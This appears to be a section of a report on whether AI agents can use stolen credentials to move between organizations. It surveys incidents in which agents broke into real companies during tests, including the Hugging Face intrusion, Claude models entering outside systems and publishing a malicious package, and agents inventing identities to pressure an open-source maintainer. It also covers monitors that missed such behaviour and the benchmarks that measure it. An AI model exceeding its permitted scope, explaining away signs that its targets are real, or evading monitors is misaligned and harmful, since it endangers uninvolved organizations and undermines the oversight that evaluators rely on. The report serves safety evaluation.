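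Most test scores measure one agent working alone, but this incident involved many agents. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated, had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some assigned tasks, and others shared credentials or methods that worked. No human directed any of this, but OpenAI had created the conditions, including reduced safeguards and, for some agents, far more computation than its products allow.

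The facts of this case are better established than those of any other, because both Hugging Face, the target, and OpenAI, whose agents were involved, investigated it. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

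The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, so their account is independent in an important sense. But they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and it was not their job to confirm it. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

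### What access led to what

The agents started inside one of two separate organizations, OpenAI and Hugging Face, and ended up with administrator-level access in the other. This may look like proof that AI agents can move between organizations.

However, the agents got into Hugging Face using credentials from Hugging Face's own site, not from OpenAI. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset there, and the agents used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's software. Breaking through OpenAI's controls had given the agents an internet connection, which any ordinary attacker already has.

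The intrusion is therefore very strong evidence that agents can break into a real company running its own defenses, but weaker evidence that they can take something from one organization and use it to enter another.

The case also involved a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer had put an application online that ran code submitted by anyone, with no login. An agent took over the application's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, and agents used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says that its own platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way" and that the incident affected no other customer, and OpenAI agrees.

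The agents used one organization's system to attack another's, but it is less clear whether they needed to. The container gave them a machine on the internet to work from. Another machine might have done just as well, because the container did not hold a password that gave access to Hugging Face.

The agents provided a better example of using credentials across organizations once they were inside Hugging Face. They used secrets from its production systems to make an access token, and an agent used the token to download a private file from a user's account. Access to a supplier had exposed a customer's data, somewhat as it did in the Salesloft intrusion. But the file was stored on Hugging Face, so the agent didn't have to enter any system the customer ran or get past the customer's own defenses.

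In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, all through publicly exposed credentials. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. OpenAI had seen no evidence of a wider effect on those services. The four accounts do not count as four more compromised organizations, because logging in to one person's account is not the same as breaking into the company that provides it.

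### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases of a Claude model getting into real organizations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case in a set of transcripts the review had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

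All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests that Irregular had built. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

| Model | Runs | What it got into | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Third parties' systems | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
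| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's systems, including a production database | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A security company's database | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's online application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The Mythos 5 run comes closest to an AI agent using stolen credentials to move between organizations. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

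Mythos 5, acting as a single agent with no human help, stole and reused credentials on a real network. But the scanner and the database belonged to the same company, so it moved within one organization. It had entered that company through a package it published itself, not through access to another company.

The run also suggests that an agent may sometimes get into another organization by trying whatever it finds, without knowing whose system it is entering. Mythos 5 had never heard of the security company when it published the package, and it mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Knowing who owns a credential would still help an intruder who wanted a particular victim.

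No person steered these runs, and each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The evidence about them comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the activity themselves. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to think that everything they met was simulated. In a later assessment, it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% as real.

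The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to admit that the internet might be real, but it still took out-of-scope actions about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

This revision concerns why the models acted as they did. It does not change the record of which systems they entered, which is the evidence relevant to their ability.

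OpenAI had a similar incident in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the same site. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other labs in the same testing environment. A mistake in one company's test setup contributed to both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so they are not independent discoveries of the same behavior.

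### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in late July 2026. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the agents' task was to compromise three connected simulated environments and recover a flag.

In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people and organizations that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour.

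AISI found no real-world harm from the incident, and its summary does not describe an agent getting into another organization's internal systems. The incident is therefore better evidence of what agents will try than of what they can do. AISI's analysis of whether the agents knew they were acting in the real world has given mixed results.

Unlike most incidents, this one has a known total number of runs. Models went out of bounds in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%).

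These results don't establish stable rates, even for misbehavior. One Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. A new set of 122 runs without the leftover credentials and instructions or the faulty prompt might produce quite different results.

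### An espionage campaign against about 30 organizations

In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human attackers deliberately used AI to target about 30 organizations. Anthropic's own threat intelligence team reported its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Guru and colleagues add that the attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

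The attackers built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the agent could carry out attacks instead of just advising on them. People set the strategy, and the AI then explored networks, broke in, collected credentials, and used them to move through a victim's cloud systems, making many decisions without waiting for an operator. A person directed the final removal of data.

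The campaign chained together the stages of an attack, as Guru and colleagues describe, but the stages they describe took place inside one victim's environment. They do not report that credentials from one victim gave access to another, so the campaign appears to have attacked its targets in parallel rather than using one to reach the next. The figure of about 30 is the number of targets, not successful break-ins.

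The campaign shows that an AI agent can steal and reuse credentials within a real organization, with people choosing the goals. It does not show that AI can spread from company to company, though people are likely to cite it as proof of that.

The facts come from Anthropic, which was well placed to see what the attackers did because they were using its model. A model provider sees much less of what happens to the victims. It can see that an agent used a key successfully, but it may not know which other organizations' systems the key would have opened or what the victim's defenders noticed.

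### What the count of techniques missed

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues mapped a much larger set of misuse cases to ATT&CK. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded 13,873 observations of attackers' techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm.

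The number of techniques correlated only weakly with that score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in risk. The median account used 16 techniques. The attackers behind the November campaign used 30 and received the maximum score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number. The attackers stood out because their software let the AI link the techniques together and act on the results.

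The low correlation supports the argument that covering many techniques doesn't show an ability to chain them. The support is limited because Anthropic designed the risk score itself and used Claude to grade some of it, so the low correlation might partly reflect faults in the score. Guru and colleagues checked one possible fault by removing the attackers' technical sophistication from the formula, and the ranking of the top six accounts stayed the same.

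Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Far more accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, including 560 that used it to develop malware.

The 6.5% is a share of banned accounts that had left enough detail to classify, so it is weak evidence about attackers in general. It reflects what people asked for as well as what the model could do. ATT&CK's label also doesn't separate moves within a company from moves between companies. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that ATT&CK also has no entry for an AI that decides by itself where to go next.

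### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

One well-documented case is enough to show that AI agents can break into real companies, and the Hugging Face incident is such a case. Estimating how often they would succeed requires a count of attempts, which is missing for most of the incidents.

The Hugging Face case shows why it is difficult to estimate a success rate from real incidents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those experiments, and about 700 of them, a few percent at most, joined the attack. These agents pooled what they learned and attacked the same company, so they count as roughly one success against one target rather than 700 separate attempts. OpenAI says the agents also tried various other attacks and failed, but doesn't say how many.

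Anthropic's figures look more promising for calculating a rate, with a numerator of seven runs and a denominator of 141,006. However, the fourth incident came from outside those 141,006 runs. Anthropic chose them because the model could have obtained internet access, but it has not said how many had an open connection. Runs in which the agent could not reach the internet, or had no reason to try, gave it no opportunity to attack anyone.

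Some incidents have probably also gone unnoticed, especially at companies that do not review old transcripts. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, and OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. However, successful attacks are more likely to attract attention than failed ones, so the known cases tend to overstate how often attacks succeed.

Conditions also varied, even within a single case. At OpenAI, agents running a different model found secrets that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access, a much easier task than the earlier agents had faced.

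Ability is also hard to separate from willingness. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym runs, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The model presumably knew as much about hacking in both conditions. So an agent that never leaves the test may be unable to, or may not try, and the count of incidents would be the same in either case.

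The cases also lack a common measure of difficulty. OpenAI describes the systems its agents attacked as hardened, but in Anthropic's first three incidents the models got in with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. An agent that can succeed with those methods can't necessarily break into a hardened system.

### How testing changed

All three organizations halted some of their tests. AISI stopped the related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models while it investigated. OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym and shut down the research model that had led the attack. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber tests, then resumed both under new rules.

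Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The test should run in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, connected only to the model itself. Evaluators should check the seal before each evaluation.
- Under close supervision, the model should first try to break out of the environment, so that people can repair any weakness it finds.
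- Evaluators should confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt should list what the agent may and may not attack, and should tell it not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none.
- A monitor should watch the run as it happens and stop it if the agent goes out of bounds.

AISI used to grant internet access on its ranges fairly freely, but now requires evaluators to justify it. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that the intended route works. On October 1, it published an update on completed changes and remaining work. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and more computing power for monitoring the models' reasoning.

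When Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule at the top of a prompt may have little effect 20 hours later, so written limits can't replace a sealed environment.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably detected the behavior in its incidents. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

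### What a sealed test leaves out

These changes seem clearly right, because an evaluator should not expose strangers to an agent instructed to attack. But the changes also remove some of the conditions that matter most for movement between organizations.

The largest loss in a sealed range is the internet. The credentials that gave access to Hugging Face were in a public dataset, and the agents had to find them, test them and work out what each one could access. A sealed range can include an imitation of that dataset, but its credentials would be planted. The agent also loses the real cloud services through which companies connect to their suppliers, as it did on Zero Energy.

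If the prompt names organization B as a permitted target, the agent no longer has to discover that B exists or that a credential from A might work there. Evaluators can partly avoid this by giving a range of network addresses without saying who owns them. AISI's July prompt came fairly close to this, since it identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone.

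Requiring every task to have a solution is harder to reconcile with realism, since real intruders have no such guarantee. But there is good reason to avoid impossible tasks, because they helped drive the agents out of bounds at both OpenAI and AISI. Evaluators could confirm that a route exists without telling the agent, which would preserve some of the uncertainty that real intruders face.

Live monitoring can also distort a score. If the monitor stops a run because the agent was approaching something forbidden, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the agent would have solved the task. Agents that explore more aggressively are likely to have more of their runs stopped this way, and finding a way into a second organization requires a lot of exploration.

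Limiting an agent's connection to fetching tools may not contain it. OpenAI tried roughly this, with a package service that let agents install software without contacting the internet directly, and the agents escaped through it. Anthropic still allows for tests that need the internet, provided that it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. For an attack meant to cross from one organization to another, the monitor would have to distinguish a permitted crossing from a forbidden one before the agent completed it.

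## Whether results within one organization carry over to several

Evaluators can't let agents attack organizations that haven't agreed to be tested, so nearly all the evidence about agents and stolen credentials comes from inside single organizations. Applying it to movement between organizations requires assuming that the ability carries over. That assumption is more plausible for some parts of the task, such as finding a credential in organization A, than for others, such as coping with organization B's defenders.

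### Why the ability might carry over

The search for credentials happens entirely inside organization A, so an agent that can find passwords in a company with no partners can presumably find them in a company with partners. The ability to use a credential should also carry over fairly well. The Salesloft intruder's access tokens, for example, worked at many companies. These are inferences, because nobody seems to have published a test that compares the same agent within one organization and between two.

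Language models seem suited to trying credentials they find in new places. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, point out that a conventional vulnerability scanner that finds a file of account details won't use them in its other tests. They built an agent that could adapt its plan to its findings and ran it on a practice Active Directory network. In early 2025 it compromised some user accounts but made only initial attempts at moving between machines. Less than two years later, GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy's research forest in every run. This ability has grown so quickly inside company networks that it may well extend to moving between organizations.

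Agents don't always stop at the boundary the designers intended. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacking agent that couldn't reach its intended targets went after the platform hosting the range, the management network and the defending agent's machine. In one experiment it read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator credentials for the monitoring system and for every machine under the defender's control. Nobody had planted those credentials for the exercise. The file was easy to reach because the two agents shared a host, and the instructions probably made it obvious what the credentials opened. Still, the agent found credentials off the planned route, as did the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

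Agents' takeovers of several forests are weaker evidence that they can move between organizations than they seem. Claude Opus 4.6 captured two simulated organizations, but it may have broken into each one separately. Zero Energy's misconfigured router meant that an agent didn't necessarily have to go through one forest to reach another.

### Why it might not

Results from one kind of security test do not always carry over to another. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, for example, exam scores were poor predictors of performance in hacking exercises.

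Finding where a credential works is the step most likely to be harder between organizations than within one. The Last Ones has around 20 machines in four subnets, according to The Decoder, so an agent could try a password on all of them, as it could in a capture-the-flag puzzle. An intruder who finds a password in a real company has no list of the outside organizations that might accept it, and trying it everywhere would take far too long and attract attention.

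The most useful measurements of this problem come from *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), which tests an AI agent on analysis rather than attack. The agent had to answer 50 questions about accounts and permissions in one live company, whose records were spread over eight platforms, including Okta, Google Workspace, GitHub and Amazon Web Services (AWS). One kind of question involves tracing a former employee from the personnel system, through an Okta account, to AWS permissions that nobody had removed. The platforms share no identifier for people, so the agent has to work out that an account on one and a role on another belong to the same person.

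Without background information about the platforms, the four models tested scored between 0.53 and 0.58 out of 1 for the correctness of their answers. With full information, they scored between 0.69 and 0.78. They did better on the yes-or-no verdict, scoring 0.74 to 0.86 even without background information, so they often detected that something was wrong but failed to identify exactly which accounts were involved.

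In tests by Yavin and colleagues, a plain description of each platform's data raised the models' correctness scores by 0.07 to 0.11, and adding a map of the connections between platforms raised them by another 0.02 to 0.06. Yavin and colleagues credit the largest gains to the map, but the description seems to explain more of the improvement in correctness. Knowing how the systems are laid out seems to matter a great deal, and an intruder arriving in a second company doesn't have that knowledge.

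These scores don't directly estimate how well an agent would attack. The agent could freely read data from all eight platforms, which makes the test easier than an intrusion, but it also had to give complete answers, whereas an intruder needs only one working account. Yavin and colleagues work for Sola Security, which makes the agent and the map, and one of the models that judged the answers was also tested. GPT-5.5's score with full information is 0.69 in their summary table and 0.74 in their detailed table, so small differences between models mean little.

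Connections between companies also make it harder to apply results from one organization to several. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), organizations increasingly build their services out of other organizations' services, which chains permissions across providers and creates routes to greater access that "emerge only at the system level". If so, even a well-built simulation of one company can't contain the whole route. The Salesloft intrusion used this kind of connection.

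Zero Energy leaves such connections out, and Zorz notes that it also has no legacy clutter. Clutter can matter, because the SILENTSHIELD team got its passwords from a file left over from a former employee. Old accounts for contractors and partners seem a likely source of credentials for other organizations, although that is a guess.

Each organization also has its own defenders, so an agent entering a new one may have to learn again what sets off alarms, with less information about what normal activity looks like there.

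Still, SILENTSHIELD showed that crossing into another organization isn't always harder than moving within one, so results from one organization could understate an agent's ability to reach others as well as overstate it. These results are good evidence of how well an agent finds and uses credentials, weaker evidence of how well it recognizes where a credential works, and weaker still of how well it copes with unfamiliar defenders.

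### Whether forests can stand in for organizations

At best, most ranges approximate multiple organizations with several Active Directory forests in one company. These forests reproduce one of the four properties of a separate organization well and the other three less well.

They reproduce separate identity systems best, since each forest has its own accounts. But every forest runs the same Microsoft software, so an agent that has worked out the first already knows roughly how the second is organized. Moving to another company, by contrast, might mean going from Active Directory to Okta or Google Workspace. Even the single company in Yavin and colleagues' benchmark uses two different identity providers.

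A company can give each forest its own administrators, or the same few people can run them all and reuse their passwords. Claude Opus 4.6 broke through on the network with two simulated organizations by using the password of an administrator they shared. Two real companies are much less likely to share an administrator, unless they use the same contractor.

Separate Active Directory forests are very weak evidence of separate monitoring, because one security team or system can watch any number of forests, as happens on the two-organization network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

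One company can authorize a test of all its forests, so they completely lack the fourth property. This is a large part of their appeal to evaluators. It makes little technical difference, but it affects what the agent learns from its instructions. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* concludes that agents need the same kind of limits on scope as human testers, and an agent can learn from those limits which networks exist.

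A confirmed move between Active Directory forests would be decent evidence that an agent can use a credential across a boundary between account systems. It would be much weaker evidence that the agent could recognize a connection to an unrelated company or keep operating despite that company's defenders.

### The AI Security Institute's test of its own cloud platform

Forests also leave out the cloud, where many of the connections between companies are. In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described an exercise in which the institute used several frontier models to test its own research platform. AISI wanted to see first-hand what a capable model could do in a defended cloud environment and to fix whatever the models found.

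The target was a staging copy of the platform, hosted on AWS, with the same defenses and detection systems as the live version but no real data. The exercise assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. It therefore tested how far an attacker could spread from that initial access.

AISI tried three methods over two weeks:

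- A commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's source code.
- An autonomous agent probed the running environment.
- A security researcher steered a model and approved each action before it ran.

The code review was the easiest method to start and took the most staff time. It produced the most reports of serious problems, but many of the problems were less serious than the model's reports indicated or impossible to exploit, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which. The other two methods needed more preparation and gave more conclusive results.

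Both of those methods found a previously unknown misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Exploiting it required linking five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for under £150 in text tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Those figures exclude the time of AISI's engineering, security and cyber staff, which almost certainly cost far more.

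This is better evidence than most range results in one respect, because the weaknesses were real mistakes in a system that people depend on. AISI also compares the skills involved to those its cyber ranges test. That supports the idea that results carry over from simulated company networks to a real cloud platform, even though the settings differ considerably. But the platform belonged to one organization, and AISI doesn't report how many of the agents' attempts failed.

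The detection results fit the carry-over argument less well. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system watching the same environment identified some of the agent's aggressive behavior as abnormal, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. An agent that goes unnoticed in one company could therefore easily set off alarms in another that has better detection software.

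### Other tests in cloud environments

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, built a group of cooperating AI agents called Zealot, which Digital Today covered in April 2026. Unit 42 put Zealot in an isolated Google Cloud environment with deliberate weaknesses and told it only to steal sensitive data from a database service, which it did. During the tests, the agents also moved from one virtual network into a linked one, where they obtained a service account (an account meant for software) with much broader permissions.

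That is a small version of using access in one place to gain more in another, but Unit 42 had built both networks. The scaffold also handled part of the task. Its supervising agent kept a shared record of every credential and decided which specialist should act next, so the specialists didn't have to remember what the others had found.

Unit 42 concludes that AI-driven cloud attacks have "reached functional maturity", but it also reports that people had to step in when agents went in circles or spent too long on an address that a human could see was irrelevant. This weakness would probably hinder an attack more in a second organization, where nearly everything is unfamiliar. Unit 42 doesn't name the models or give a success rate, so the result shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it works.

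The security company Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* tests combinations of models and agent software on 257 challenges, 20 of which involve exploiting mistakes in cloud settings. *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* lists the environments covered as AWS, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Gemini 3 Pro had the best cloud score, solving eight of the 20 challenges (40%) in Google's own agent software. It solved only three in another company's software.

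Claude Opus 4.8 got 90% in the category for programming interfaces and 30% in the cloud category. The gap could mean that skills don't carry over well to the cloud, or that the cloud tasks were harder. Wiz counts the best of three attempts each combination makes at a task, and its ranking doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Mythos model, so 40% is a poor estimate of what the strongest models could do by late 2026. Nothing on the page indicates that any task includes a second organization.

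Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is the hardest of these tests to classify because Irregular doesn't disclose how many organizations any scenario includes. It keeps the scenarios private so that models can't memorize them. The scenarios are based on real incidents and include networks with trust relationships, monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, and simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them. In some scenarios, the model has to extract login details from recordings of meetings. Irregular treats deciding which credential opens which machine as a central part of lateral movement, and this is much closer to moving between organizations with stolen credentials than what most benchmarks test.

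### What the main tests cover

The first four columns of the table show whether each test includes a second organization with the named property. "Cloud identity" means accounts and permissions managed through a cloud service.

| Test | Own administrators | Own identity system | Own monitoring | Own authority to permit a test | Cloud identity | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, The Last Ones | No | No | No | No | Not documented | No |
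| AISI, Zero Energy | No | Separate forests, one company | No | No | No | Automatic protection only |
| MHBench, original version | No | No | No | No | Not documented | No |
| Mamun and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Not documented | Automatic protection only |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, two-organization network | Not documented | Yes, separate forests | No, shared | In the scenario only | Not documented | In some runs |
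| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Monitoring tools that respond |
| AISI, own cloud platform | No | No | No | No | Yes | Monitoring, response not documented |
| Unit 42, Zealot | No | No | No | No | Yes | Not documented |
| Wiz, cloud tasks | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
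| Yavin and colleagues | No | Several providers, one company | No | No | Yes | None, analysis only |

No test in the table has a documented second organization with all four properties. The network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes closest. It is the only one with two organizations, which are in separate Active Directory forests but share monitoring. The tests that clearly involve cloud identity each take place inside one organization. None of the tests is documented as combining cloud access tokens with separately run companies, as the Salesloft intrusion did.

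Evidence for the defenders column may arrive sooner than evidence for the others. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute said its future work would include ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy, which followed in December, only partly carried out this plan.

*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on generating attack routes for cyber defense exercises, describes existing evaluations of AI attack tools as similarly narrow, focusing on single machines, flat networks, specific subjects such as Active Directory, or simulated environments. The only benchmark with several machines it identified was MHBench. The paper dates from January, and the field has moved quickly since. Companies also keep some of their tests private, so a benchmark with several organizations could exist without outsiders knowing. CyScenarioBench might qualify, since Irregular bases its scenarios on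 real incidents, some of which begin with a supplier.
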